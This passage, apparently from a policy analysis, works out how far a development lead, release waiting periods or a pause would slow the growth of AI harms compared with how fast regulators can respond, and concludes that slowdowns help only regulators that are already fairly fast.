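A one-year lead provides far less than that. Using it to stretch an 18-month period over 30 months would slow development 1.7-fold and lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 6. The hard limit on control latency would then rise from about 10 months to 17, and the comfortable limit from 1.7 months to about 3. An agency that takes four years to make a rule would still far exceed both. Only a long international slowdown could help it, and even Plan A's date of 2040 is just 14 years away. For a regulator with an 80-month delay to control a harm comfortably, the harm would have to take that long to double once.

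The waiting periods would slow development even less. If each wait added its full length to the two and a half months between a leading developer's releases, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.3, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 6.4 and 7.9. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait, and many releases do not advance the frontier.

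Unlike a lasting slowdown, a pause lets growth return to its old rate once it ends. A 12-month pause during a four-year rulemaking would cut the growth in METR's time horizon from 10,000-fold to about 1,000-fold. That would hardly help the rulemaking, but a year is long enough to finish a specific task, such as a testing standard that is nearly ready.

Slowing capability research also does nothing about harms that spread through the use of existing models. Criminals who reinvest the proceeds of AI fraud can keep using the models they have, and a rule that reserves 70 per cent of computing power for customers might make those models cheaper to use. For such harms *D* stays the same, so only a faster response would help.

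Where a slowdown does reduce the growth of a harm, it helps a regulator most if the regulator is already fairly fast. With a doubling time of six months and a control latency of eight months, the harm would grow 2.5-fold before the response took effect. That latency is less than half the hard limit but nearly three times the delay that comfortable control allows.
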